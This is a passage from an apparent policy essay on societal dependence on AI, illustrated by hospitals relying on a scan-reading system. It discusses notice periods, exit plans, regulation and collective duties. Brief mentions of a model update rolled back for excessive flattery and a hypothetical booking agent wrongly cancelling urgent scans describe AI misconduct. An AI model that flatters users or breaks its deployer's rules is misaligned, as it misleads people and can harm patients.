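Whoever carries out a duty bears some burdens even when someone else pays. The ministry's staff can't work on a maternity ward while they are setting up the course, and an expert who teaches every evening loses that free time. A party that pays may also expect some control. If the developer funds the course directly, it could press for lessons in using its software rather than in reading scans without it. The ministry would do better to collect the money through a levy and let the doctors set the syllabus.

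### When somebody doesn't do their share

Suppose the course reopens at its old cost of €2 million a year and, for simplicity, the forty hospitals split this equally, at €50,000 each. Eight hospitals refuse to pay although they can afford to, which leaves the course €400,000 short. The other 32 could cover this by paying €62,500 each, and would have to if they have a duty to take up the slack.

The philosopher Liam Murphy thinks nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their share. David Miller argues in *Taking up the slack?* that responsibility stays with those who shirk it and doesn't pass to those who comply. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and that they would suffer far more than the people asked to do extra.

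In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) accepts that taking up slack is unfair but blames the people who leave it. Suppose two children are drowning, and two adults could each easily save one. One adult does nothing, so the other saves both children with great difficulty. The idle adult has wronged the child they should have saved, and has also wronged the rescuer by making her do twice her share, which Finley calls "burden dumping". On this view, the 32 hospitals must take up at least some of the slack, and the eight still owe what they owed before.

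Each of the eight might try an excuse like the one about closing the course. In another of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and three adults can each save at most three. One adult saves three while Smith and Jones do nothing. Smith points out that if only he had helped, the first adult would still have had to save three, so his inaction added nothing to her burden. Jones can say the same. Finley answers with the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of causation, which treats each person's action or inaction as a force pushing for or against an outcome. On this account, both men pushed towards the unfair result, even though neither could have prevented it alone.

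L. J. Cohen worried that a duty to take up slack would tempt people to leave slack for others. If the eight hospitals know that the others will pay, they have less reason to pay themselves. Finley replies that they are still doing wrong, but doesn't address whether they will be tempted. Letting the 32 recover their money would deal with the temptation. Finley suggests that the unfairness should count against the people who didn't contribute when we decide what compensation they owe. The eight owe €50,000 each, a total of €400,000, which would give each of the 32 back €12,500. The ministry could take it out of the defaulters' next grants.

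Finley counts someone as a burden dumper only if they are to blame for their failure, so a hospital that can't pay its share owes the others nothing for covering it.

Recovery also helps keep willing parties from giving up. In 2013 a ship carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa, and more than 300 of them died. Italy started a naval rescue programme, which Finley says people credit with saving some 200,000 lives in about a year. Italy asked the rest of the European Union for help because of the cost. The EU replaced the programme with one that critics said focused on border control, and thousands of people still die or go missing in the Mediterranean each year.

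How much of the defaulters' share the 32 must cover depends partly on how urgent the need is. If the AI has failed and scans are piling up, a hospital with spare experts should lend them even if others have refused, because patients could die while it argues about fairness. The annual cost of a training course is less urgent, so there is more time to pursue the defaulters first.

The hospitals' own interests suggest a minimum that we can ask of them. We estimated earlier that the course is worth €75,000 a year to each hospital. If 27 hospitals pay, each pays about €74,000 and still gains slightly, but if only 26 pay, each pays about €77,000, which is more than the course is worth to it. So the hospitals can cover up to 13 defaulters without a net sacrifice, and they would have a poor excuse for letting the course close because eight defaulted.

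A further question is whether the state may force them to pay extra. Stemplowska discusses this in connection with refugees in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*. Some philosophers think people who have done their share have at most a humanitarian obligation to do more, which nobody may enforce. Others, including Stemplowska, think a duty to take up slack can be enforceable under certain conditions. In the hospital case, a ministry that can force the willing hospitals to pay more can usually force the eight to pay what they owe, and it should do that first.

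### An ordering and its strongest rival

The duty to act should fall first to the party whose role covers the task, provided that the role comes with the power to do it. People then know in advance whose task it is, so several able parties don't all wait for each other. If nobody's role covers the task, it should fall to whoever can do it well with the least burden, at least until someone creates a suitable role. Vulnerability mainly affects how quickly whoever has the duty must act and how much we can ask of them. Cheapest avoidance helps them choose a method.

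The duty to pay should follow a different order:

1. Those at fault pay for the damage their fault did.
2. Those who gained from the injustice give up those gains, as far as the remaining cost requires.
3. Everyone else with a connection to the problem shares the rest by equal sacrifice, leaving out those who can't afford it.

Fault comes before gain because it would be unfair to take an innocent party's profits while a guilty one keeps its money. Contribution without fault counts only at the last step, as a reason why the hospitals should share the remaining cost.

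The strongest rival principle assigns both duties first to whoever helped to cause the lock-in, and to others only if the contributors can't carry them out. This is simpler, gives everyone a reason to be careful, and doesn't make the ministry permanently responsible for fixing problems that others caused. It also fits the common view that someone who breaks a window should arrange the repair as well as pay for it.

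In the basic case, under the rival view, the hospitals would organise and pay for the new course, and the developer would keep its €18 million. Under the ordering above, the ministry would organise the course and the developer would pay nearly half the cost. The rival view would be easier to defend if the hospitals had known what they were doing. Since they didn't, it is hard to see why a party that innocently lost should pay before one that innocently gained.

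Suppose the developer had secretly paid hospitals to leave. Under both views, it would have to pay, but under the rival view it would also be in charge of training the doctors who could replace its product. The developer would have a strong reason to train them badly, so the ministry should still run the course.

The two views also differ while there is still time to save the course. If 15 hospitals have left and 25 remain, the rival view requires the 15 to come back. The ordering requires the ministry to stop the other 25 from leaving, and to charge the 15 for their places if they had been warned. The rival view has some advantage if the ministry is slow, because the hospitals that left know they did and could return tomorrow. But each of them would have to trust the others not to leave again, and only the ministry can ensure that they stay.

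## What developers, deployers and regulators each owe

A developer, a hospital and a health ministry can each make and carry out decisions, so each can hold duties as a single agent. Porter and colleagues treat institutions this way, although they think an institution's moral agency ultimately reduces to its members' moral agency. A duty given to "the hospital" will therefore achieve little unless somebody there is assigned to carry it out.

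They also propose four tests for the duties of a role. A duty should be clear, suited to its context (including effort in proportion to the risk), achievable, and compatible with the holder's other duties. "Don't make society dependent on AI" fails the first test, because no developer could tell whether it had complied. "Give hospitals a year's notice before withdrawing a system" is clear enough, though it might not be achievable for a small company.

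### Notice before a model disappears

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had grown attached to its manner. OpenAI restored it for paying users within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew it for good. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though that could have been several hundred thousand people. Businesses that had connected their own software to GPT-4o could keep using it for the time being.

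Most of these users weren't locked in, since they could move to another model the same afternoon. But Altman's promise shows why a duty to give notice should specify a minimum period. Two weeks may have seemed plenty to OpenAI but very little to someone who used the model every day. Anthropic has been more specific, promising customers in its published policy at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the weights of these models (the numbers that make up a trained model) for at least as long as the company exists. It could use the stored weights to bring back an old model, but it did not promise to run one for customers who still needed it.

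Sixty days' notice is enough for a firm that uses AI to draft letters but too short for a hospital, since even the US Defense Department took about seven months to replace Claude. But if every customer had a right to a year's notice, developers would have to run old models for people who could switch in an hour. A better rule would give longer notice, up to perhaps 18 months, to customers who can show through tested exit plans that they need it. Those customers could pay for the extension. If keeping an old scan-reading model running cost €1.2 million a year, each of the forty hospitals would pay €30,000 a year.

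Developers also need to be able to withdraw a dangerous model immediately. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering, and it would have been unreasonable to wait 18 months to do so. The case for immediate withdrawal is much stronger when a system starts missing tumours. A bankrupt developer may also be unable to honour a notice period. So notice can make an exit easier, but hospitals still need some way to work without the system.

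A developer can also change a model without withdrawing it, and doctors may then keep checking for the old version's mistakes. The developer should therefore announce significant changes, describe the known differences, and let hospitals run both versions side by side for a while.

### Taking the work along

The European Union's Data Act already gives customers some rights when they switch between "data processing services", a category of cloud services that probably includes most AI that customers use over the internet. A supplier can require at most two months' notice, and must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days while keeping the service running. A supplier that can show this deadline is technically unfeasible can take up to seven months, and a customer that needs longer can extend the transfer period once.

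The supplier must also support the customer's exit strategy, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching. That ban doesn't cover services built mostly to one customer's specifications, so a hospital with a heavily customised system might still have to pay.

The Data Act doesn't require suppliers to hand over trade secrets. The hospital would get back its scans, and probably its doctors' corrections, but not the model trained on them. This is reasonable because a developer that had to give its model to every departing customer would soon have little left to sell. To switch systems, the hospital mainly needs its instructions, its doctors' corrections, and a set of difficult scans for testing the replacement.

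Deciding what to export is harder when AI agents do the work. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes this problem in software development, where agents continually produce plans, stored context and trial versions of code, and overwrite many of them. A customer that received only the finished program might not know why the agent had built it that way. Developers should at least keep the instructions, tests and main design decisions in a form that people and rival systems can use.

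### Disclosure and design

A developer can sometimes see dependence growing before its customers do. Each hospital knows how its own doctors use a scan-reading system, but a developer that runs the system online may have records from all forty hospitals that use it. Suppose independent tests show that the system consistently misreads 5% of scans. In the first year doctors change 4% of its readings, and three years later they change 1%. Even if every change corrects an error, doctors now catch only one error in five. Either they have stopped checking carefully or they can no longer spot the mistakes.

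The developer should report such figures to each hospital and send the regional totals to the regulator. The developer already has these figures, so sharing them mostly helps others. The Data Act imposes a weaker duty that requires suppliers to tell customers about services that are very complex or costly to leave. That would cover an awkward file format but not a loss of skill among the customer's staff.

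Developers should also avoid designs that deepen dependence for its own sake. They can't avoid all dependence, because people rely more on a product when it gets better. One test is whether the developer would still want a feature if it made leaving no harder. An assistant that remembers how a doctor likes her reports laid out passes, because the memory is useful to her and the developer can let her take it elsewhere. A secret file format with no technical advantage fails, as does a discount for hospitals that withdraw from the training course.

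Other cases are less clear. The system might have a practice mode that hides its reading until the doctor has written her own, and the developer might want to remove this mode because few hospitals use it. That could be an ordinary commercial decision. But if the mode costs little to maintain and the hospitals have no other convenient way to practise, the developer should keep it.

### What a developer owes to people who aren't its customers

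A developer might accept these duties to its customers but deny that it owes anything to anyone else. It could argue that hospitals have lawyers and can bargain for longer notice, and that patients should take their complaints to the hospital, which chose the system and knows its patients. It could add that a developer with duties to everyone its product might affect could never be sure that it had done enough.

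This is a sensible account of who should deal with patients from day to day, but patients have the most to lose and no part in negotiating the contract. A hospital that saves €30,000 by accepting short notice leaves most of the risk with its patients, who may never hear about the contract.

Robinson, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Infrastructural justice for responsible software engineering*, give an example of the harm that can result when engineers take a narrow view of their job. An engineer wrote a program that moved an X-ray device to different heights above a table, exactly as the customer's specification required. The specification did not properly account for who would be on the table, and when a technician later set the device to "table-top height", it crushed a patient.

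Robinson and colleagues apply Young's social connection model to software and extend responsibility to everyone involved in developing it, including users and the non-users it affects. Spreading responsibility this widely would make it hard to say what any one developer had to do. Duties of notice and disclosure largely avoid this problem, because a developer can fulfil them through the hospitals and the regulator, and so protect patients whose names it never learns. Compensation law already lets injured patients claim from developers with whom they have no contract, so the idea that developers can owe something to strangers is hardly new.

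Developers that publish their models' weights can't take a model back, so customers can keep running it, and the developers may not know who those customers are. In that case, any company that runs the model for hospitals is better placed to give notice and report on dependence.

### A fallback that somebody has tried

Deployers that use AI for important work need to have a fallback and test it. A hospital can do this without endangering patients by having doctors read scans for a week without seeing the AI's answers. The AI keeps running in the background, and someone else compares both sets of readings before treatment begins.

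Suppose the hospital normally handles 400 scans a day, of which 60 are urgent, and the doctors manage 120 a day during the test. They can read all the urgent scans and 60 others, but 280 a day join the queue. After five working days, 1,400 patients are waiting. The test shows that the hospital could probably cope with a short failure, but that one lasting months would require outside help or a way to do fewer scans. The hospital would learn much less from a written plan saying that "clinical staff will revert to manual reading".

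Doctors also need regular practice, because passing a test this year is weak evidence of what they will be able to do in five years. If the AI reads 50,000 scans a year and doctors first read 1,000 of them unaided, at ten minutes each, the practice will take about 167 hours and cost the hospital €20,000 at €120 an hour. Reserving 20% of scans would cost €200,000, and in Park and colleagues' simulations that quota still left people with less than a third of full capability.

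The hospital could get more from a small budget by giving the practice to fewer doctors. If four doctors share the 1,000 scans, each reads 250 a year, compared with 50 if 20 share them. Those four are more likely to stay good enough to teach the others. The hospital would then depend on four people who could retire or leave, so it should keep adding new doctors to the group.

Aviation offers a precedent. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported that pilots were making more errors when they flew by hand, and encouraged airlines to have them do so more often when conditions were suitable. The recommendation was not binding.

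### Exit plans, and the authority to stop

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A bank must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must write down its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Before signing a contract, it must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier.

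Hospitals could adopt most of these rules, with one change. DORA requires plans for moving a service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. A bank could probably comply by planning to replace one company's AI with another's, even if nobody at the bank could do the work without AI. For tasks where a general failure of AI would seriously harm people, a hospital should plan both to change supplier and to work without AI.

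A supervisor must also be able to stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

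A hospital with no fallback may be unable to carry out this duty safely. Suppose its system starts to miss one tumour in ten. If the hospital keeps using the system, one in ten patients with tumours will go undiagnosed, but if it stops, nobody will read the scans and all ten will. A manager could reasonably keep it running. Since a duty should be achievable, anyone who thinks hospitals should suspend dangerous systems has a reason to require a fallback too, which Article 26 does not do.

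The power to stop an AI system should belong to someone who is present when the problem appears, such as the senior radiologist on duty. If she has to call the finance director first, she may wait too long. Others can review her decision afterwards.

Deployers of AI agents also have to keep records that show where supervision failed. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, which point to different responsible parties. Suppose a hospital's AI booking agent cancels a cancer patient's scan. If the hospital never told the agent which appointments to protect, the hospital should answer for that. If the agent broke a clear rule, the developer probably bears more of the responsibility. If the agent had been cancelling urgent scans for weeks, somebody at the hospital should have noticed. Without the original instructions and the logs, nobody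 could tell which had happened.

Article 26 doesn't bind anyone yet, because an amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which would normally include medical scan readers. The EU said in the amending regulation that technical standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the old date could have greatly increased costs.

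Deployers already have a duty to support their staff's "AI literacy" (Data Protection Report, 2026). Learning how an AI system works should help doctors supervise it, but this does not replace practice at reading scans.

### Is all this a waste of money?

A manager may object that these duties require paying doctors to do slowly what a machine already does well. The 167 hours doctors spend on practice are hours they don't spend with patients. If every task that uses AI required similar practice, the total time lost could be enormous.

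The objection is right about routine tasks, such as writing letters, and about tasks that people could never do. If a system predicts heart disease from patterns that no doctor can see, it would be pointless to have doctors practise that prediction. The hospital only needs a safe way to treat patients without it, such as using an older risk score. DORA similarly adjusts its requirements to the importance of a service and the risks of depending on it.

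For scans that decide who gets cancer treatment, the objection leaves out a benefit of the spending. A doctor who reads a scan before looking at the AI's answer is checking the AI as well as practising. Leaving aside the doctors' own mistakes, a system with a 5% error rate would disagree with them on about 50 of the 1,000 scans. If its error rate rose to 8%, they would find about 80 disagreements, a bigger increase than chance would normally produce. The hospital might want to pay for that check even if it were certain that the AI would always be available.

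The manager should still win in some cases. If the AI became so accurate that an unaided doctor was dangerous by comparison, a second AI system built on a different model might protect patients better than the doctor could. The hospital would then be accepting dependence on AI for that task, and it should do so openly, after asking the patients and the ministry.

### What only a regulator can see

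Even if every hospital has a sensible plan, the plans may not work together. Suppose each of the 40 hospitals would respond to an AI failure by hiring six doctors from the same agency, which has 30. Any one hospital's plan is realistic, but if the AI failed everywhere, they would ask for 240 doctors. No hospital can discover this from its own plan, so someone has to collect all 40 plans and add up the numbers.

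Financial regulators have started this kind of counting. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This figure measures reliance on suppliers. To measure reliance on AI itself, a regulator would have to ask how many employees could do the work without it and when they last did so.

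The United Kingdom also supervises some suppliers directly. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the first four "critical third parties" would come under financial oversight from 13 July. In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority, said that one failure could spread through the financial system when the same providers serve thousands of firms. But each firm remains responsible for its own contingency planning under the scheme (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*).

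The EU has a similar system under DORA. Banks keep registers of their technology contracts and report on them at least once a year. European overseers can demand documents from critical suppliers, inspect their premises and recommend changes. A supplier then has 60 days to say it will follow the recommendations or explain why it won't. Overseers can carry out inspections outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority doesn't object.

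As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or stop using a critical supplier's service. They must first consider whether this would endanger the banks' operations, and give the banks time to carry out their exit plans. The regulators' strongest power therefore depends on the banks still being able to leave the supplier. If no bank could work without the supplier, an order to leave could do more damage than the problem that prompted it.

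### A common floor, and regulators who can work unaided

A hospital or clinic that maintains a fallback may lose business to one that doesn't. Suppose two private clinics are competing for a contract to read scans. The first charges €42 a scan, €2 of which pays for staff to practise reading scans without AI, and the second charges €40. If they are equally accurate, a buyer under pressure to save money will choose the second, and the first will soon be tempted to stop practising. A rule requiring both clinics to practise removes the second clinic's advantage. The rule should also apply to companies that read the region's scans from abroad, or the work may move there.

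The rule should specify a result rather than a method. A regulator could require every hospital to be able to read all urgent scans within two days of losing its AI. Some hospitals would train their own doctors and others would share a team. The regulator would have to check that the team was big enough for all the hospitals relying on it, or the problem with the agency would return.

Regulators have to avoid becoming dependent on the systems they supervise. Suppose a medical regulator uses a developer's AI to review that developer's safety reports. Its staff could gradually lose the ability to judge the reports without it, and the AI might miss the same weaknesses in its review that it missed when the developer tested it. An order to suspend the system would also stop the regulator's work.

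DORA requires the teams that examine critical suppliers to have expertise in technology and operational risk. That is a good start, but qualified people can still be out of practice. A regulator could review one report in ten without AI, use a different company's system for the rest, and compare the results. The legislature has a duty to give the regulator enough money to keep experienced staff.

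### Silicon Boundaries

A regulator that measures dependence still has to decide when to act. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (March 2026) introduced "Silicon Boundaries", an idea developed with Theia Finance Labs by analogy with planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which damage may become irreversible. A Silicon Boundary is the point at which AI starts to erode something a society needs to function, such as trust or working institutions, and begins to do more harm than good. The researchers consider nine areas, from mental health to financial markets.

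A Silicon Boundary can move, unlike a physical limit. Strong institutions and good alternatives push it further away, while weak regulation brings it closer. For example, if cheaper teaching meant the training course needed 6 hospitals instead of 11, it would survive until the 35th withdrawal instead of the 30th.

For lock-in, however, linking the point of no return to the point where harms exceed benefits is risky. People in Lambiotte's model become dependent while AI is still making them better off, and the training course closed before any patient suffered. A regulator that waited for harms to exceed benefits would have acted too late in both cases.

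A regulator would do better to track how hard it would be to stop relying on an AI system. For scan-reading, it could set a warning level at 20 participating hospitals, well above the 11 the course needs, and step in if participation fell to that level. The Oxford group plans to develop indicators and policy recommendations during a three-year programme, and a measure like this would be a useful addition.

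### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Rules meant to limit a powerful developer can end up protecting it. If compliance costs €1 million a year, a developer with annual sales of €200 million spends 0.5% of them on it, while a newcomer with sales of €2 million spends 50%. The newcomer may give up, leaving their hospital customers with one supplier instead of two.

The amended AI Act is an example of this danger. If a developer has lawfully put at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new rules apply, it can generally keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A newcomer that launches a competing system after that date must comply from the start. The original Act set a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which could limit the established developer's advantage in public hospitals.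 But the exemption still favours the systems that customers already depend on, and gives their developers a reason not to improve the design.

Suppliers can also benefit from being designated as critical, and DORA lets technology companies apply for that status. A cautious bank might prefer a supplier that regulators inspect to an unfamiliar one that they don't, although designation doesn't guarantee quality.

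Regulators can reduce the problem by making the costly duties depend on how many people rely on a developer. A company that serves one clinic shouldn't have to produce the same reports as one that serves a whole region. Notice and export duties should apply to almost everyone, because even a small developer can be indispensable to its only customer, and both are fairly cheap if planned for from the start. Easy switching helps newcomers, who need to attract customers from established companies. A blanket exemption for existing systems puts newcomers at a disadvantage, so any exemption should have an end date.

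### Duties that no law imposes

EU and UK law covers parts of this programme, especially in finance. Larger hospitals in the EU also have to plan for business continuity under cybersecurity law. Competition law might forbid the discount for leaving the training course if the developer dominated its market, and the AI Act bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. But several of the duties have no counterpart in the general law of either jurisdiction:

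- Developers don't have to give a minimum period of notice before they withdraw or substantially change a model. DORA requires banks' contracts to include notice periods for termination, but it doesn't set one length for all of them.
- Developers don't have to report signs that their customers are losing the ability to work without them.
- Deployers don't have to keep people in practice at tasks that AI has taken over.
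- Regulators don't have to count how many people in a sector could still do such tasks.
- Regulators don't have to maintain their own ability to work without the systems they supervise.

National rules for particular professions may fill some of these gaps. The EU and UK rules on suppliers do much more to help customers change supplier than to help them work without AI. This is understandable, because dependence on one supplier is easier to recognise and companies have complained about it for years.

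Legislatures should start with reporting and notice requirements. A ministry could ask every hospital once a year how many of its doctors had read at least 100 scans unaided, and developers could build a notice period into their plans for new models. Requiring unaided practice needs more care, because the evidence that doctors lose skills is mixed and nobody knows how much practice is enough. The ministry could try different amounts of practice in different hospitals for a few years, while there are still experts to judge the results.

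## What users and rival developers owe as unorganised groups

A developer, a hospital or a ministry can decide to do its duty. A region's million patients have no way of deciding anything together, and neither do three rival developers unless they create one. The patients are an unorganised group, a set of agents with no shared procedure for deciding and acting together, and so are the developers. Such a group may be able to prevent a lock-in that none of its members could prevent alone, but there is an argument that nobody in it has to:

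1. Only an agent, meaning something that can make decisions, can have a duty.
2. An unorganised group is not an agent.
3. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and no member of the group can prevent the lock-in alone.

Therefore, neither the group nor any of its members has a duty to prevent the lock-in.

This conclusion does little harm if a health ministry is able and willing to act. But a ministry can be short of money or slow to notice, and by this argument patients and doctors who see the training course failing are then allowed to do nothing.

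### Strangers in a subway car

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held described strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another, though together they could easily stop it. Held argued that such a collection can be morally responsible for failing to act if any reasonable person could see which action would help. If the right action is less obvious, the strangers may still be responsible for not organising themselves to decide what to do.

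Held also thought that if the collection is responsible, every member is, though perhaps in very different proportions. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, challenges this with a version of the case in which one passenger couldn't stop the attacker but two could. One passenger calls the police and asks the others to help her, but they look away. The passengers, including her, have failed to act together, but she did all she could and deserves no blame. Likewise, a doctor who spends a year urging colleagues to demand time for unaided practice isn't to blame if they ignore her.

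Larry May's distinction between collective and shared responsibility, which Young borrowed, helps to explain the passenger's position. Unlike a hospital's board, strangers who never became a group have made no collective decision. *Collective Inaction and Shared Responsibility* (1990) therefore argues that they share responsibility, each according to the part they could have played in getting the group to act. The doctor who tried to get the others to act bears little or no responsibility, while a respected colleague who ignored her bears more.

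Young thought May's theory dealt mainly with past harms. People's knowledge also limits this kind of blame. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, imagines someone trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted, and would blame only those who could have helped and knowingly did not. Most patients have never heard of the training course, so they aren't to blame for its closure. Once they hear that it is in danger, they need to know what to do about it.

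### A duty to get organised

Collins argues in *Abilities and Obligations* that large unorganised groups can have abilities but not duties. If Hannah can play the piano and Jane can play the flute, they can play a duet even if they have never met. Thousands of walkers can wear a path through a forest without any of them planning it. So a million patients may well be able to keep the course open. But Collins holds that the function of a duty is to guide decisions, and an unorganised group doesn't make decisions.

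Collins considers several apparent exceptions. Even if every person on Earth decided to stop climate change, there would be billions of decisions, each controlled by one person. People debating online may persuade each other, but each still makes up their own mind. She thinks even conditional promises, as when I say I'll go for a walk if you will and you agree, involve two decisions that depend on each other, not one joint decision. Similarly, a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does has not made a joint decision with the driver in front.

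Other philosophers say that the members hold a single duty jointly. Against this, Collins asks us to imagine God or aliens ordering humanity through a loudspeaker to halt climate change. Each listener would think she had been told to do something beyond her power. A patient told to "prevent dependence on AI" would have the same problem, but she could act on "ask your hospital who will read your scan if the AI fails".

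In an earlier paper, *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins gives each individual a more manageable duty, which is to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once the group exists, it has the duty to act. One person can take such steps alone, so this duty is compatible with the rule that nobody has to do the impossible. A patient can't save the training course alone, but she can join a patients' association that can bargain with the ministry.

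Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, doubts that a group needs a procedure to have a duty. In one example, a destitute woman returns a stranger's wallet without considering whether to keep it. She has done her duty not to steal without deciding to. If unconscious processes count as decisions, it is hard to see why only groups with procedures can make them. Björnsson also describes strangers on a beach who form a human chain to reach a drowning swimmer, each adjusting to the people on either side. They agreed on no procedure, yet they seem to have acted for the right reason as a group. Collins can't easily say that procedures let groups decide promptly, since some parliamentary procedures take years.

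This argument is persuasive about the beach, where everybody can see the swimmer and the next person's hand. A million patients can't see a shortage of doctors coming or watch what other patients do about it, so they are unlikely to form a chain without an organiser. Collins's newer argument is also only about large groups. Three rival developers are more like the people on the beach, because they know one another and can follow each other's products, so it is more natural to say they have a duty together. In practice, both views require each developer to approach the others.

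### Does one user's restraint matter?

A user could also use less AI without organising anybody. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) casts doubt on whether individuals have to cut back in this way. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines driving a car that burns a lot of petrol on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. Climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and his drive isn't enough to cause it. He examines a long list of moral principles and finds none that shows he must stay at home. He thinks governments have to deal with the problem and individuals should press them to do it. By the same reasoning, a patient who accepts an AI reading does nothing wrong, because the region will depend on AI either way.

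Shelly Kagan replies in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that we should look at an act's expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers make no difference to the order, but one in every 25 triggers a new crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1/25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is an order for one chicken.

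The same arithmetic can favour practising a skill. Suppose the doctors' association runs a class for every 25 doctors who sign up. A doctor who doesn't know how many have signed has a 1/25 chance that her signature will fill a class and so train all 25. On average, her signature trains one doctor, the same as if she had bought a single place.

The calculation gives much less reason to act when there is a single, distant threshold. Suppose the ministry will fund a service of unaided readings, worth €3 million a year to the region, only if 100,000 of the million patients ask for it. A patient's request secures the funding only if exactly 99,999 others ask. If she thought every total from 0 to 999,999 equally likely, her chance would be one in a million and her request would be worth €3 on average, a good return on a minute's work.

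But suppose only 10,000 patients asked last year. She might now see a one in 1,000 chance that this year's total will come within 10,000 of the threshold, with each of those roughly 20,000 totals equally likely. Her request then has a one in 20 million chance of being decisive, and is worth 15 cents. If she puts the chance of the total coming that close at one in a million, her request is worth a tiny fraction of a cent. In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019), Mark Budolfson makes the related objection that supply chains have so much slack that one purchase may be almost certain to change nothing.

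Users also influence one another. In Lambiotte's worked example, when one person stops using AI, a chain of imitation would eventually lead about 2.3 others to stop too. One user's restraint therefore has some effect, but most of those people soon go back to AI.

Julia Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) offers a reason to act that doesn't depend on the act changing the outcome. On her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way. Like the NESS test, this counts contributions that weren't individually needed, but it depends on what is still undecided when a person acts. If 95,000 patients have asked for the service with a month to go, the next request helps, even though it almost certainly won't decide the outcome. A request can't help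 if there is no real prospect of reaching 100,000.

Nefsky seems right that contributing to a success can be worthwhile even for someone whose contribution doesn't change the result. But her account doesn't specify how strong a reason this is, so the patient can't easily weigh it against an afternoon of her time. When a threshold is far from being reached, Nefsky and Kagan both give users little or no reason to act alone.

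Organising can make the threshold easier to reach. Suppose the ministry would fund the service if the doctors' association, which has 401 voting members, demanded it. If each of the other 400 members is equally likely to vote for or against the demand, one doctor's vote has about a 4% chance of deciding the result. If each is 60% likely to vote against, the chance falls to about one in 90,000, but for a €3 million service her vote still has an expected value of about €34. Her vote counts for more than a patient's request because she belongs to a small body that can already make decisions.

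### What a user can reasonably owe

A doctor who uses AI should keep enough skill to be useful without it. Reading two scans a week unaided, at ten minutes each, would take her about 17 hours over a 50-week year. This practice is useful even if no colleague does the same, because if the system fails, she can still read 48 scans in an eight-hour shift. Her hospital should give her paid time to practise, and if it doesn't, her duty is to ask for that time rather than give up her evenings.

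Users' duty to keep up a skill is strongest when other people would rely on that skill in an emergency. Patients don't have to learn to read scans, and hardly anyone needs to stay practised at formatting a bibliography. Users don't have to give up AI either, least of all patients who have no other way to get their scans read.

Users should also report failures, because they often see them first. One report can be enough to start an investigation, but people tend to assume somebody else has sent it. If five doctors notice that the system has missed the same kind of tumour and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 59% chance that nobody will. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to about 3%. So a doctor should report what she sees unless she knows a colleague already has.

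Finally, users should support collective demands through unions, professional bodies and votes. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that people have duties to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately. She adds that citizens of wealthy states have a duty to help those states meet their obligations. If the ministry should be counting the doctors who can read scans unaided but isn't, voters who know this have some duty to press it to do so.

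According to a review of Collins's book *Group Duties*, members of an unorganised group must respond to one another as well as to the danger. A doctor who wants protected practice time should therefore sign a colleague's existing petition instead of starting a rival one. An online pledge can make acting together easier if it takes effect only when, say, 200 doctors have signed, since nobody then has to act before the others.

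These duties are modest. A user who keeps some skill, reports what she sees and publicly supports a sensible demand has done her fair share, even if too few others join her. A union leader or a professor of radiology could do much more to organise others, so we can expect more of them.

### Asking the victims to help

Lock-in harms many of the people who have these duties. Young thinks this doesn't excuse them, partly because victims have information and relationships that outsiders lack. She cites research finding that monitoring schemes run by employers often fail, or even harm workers, when the workers have no real part in them. Doctors similarly know which readings they distrust and whether their colleagues still check, so a hospital that designed its oversight without them would probably miss a lot.

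Workers who try to organise may lose their jobs or suffer violence. Young says that those with no effective freedom to form a union can meet their responsibilities only if others publicise their grievances, put pressure on employers and give material help. Likewise, a junior doctor on a short contract, who could lose her job for questioning the AI, owes little until somebody protects her.

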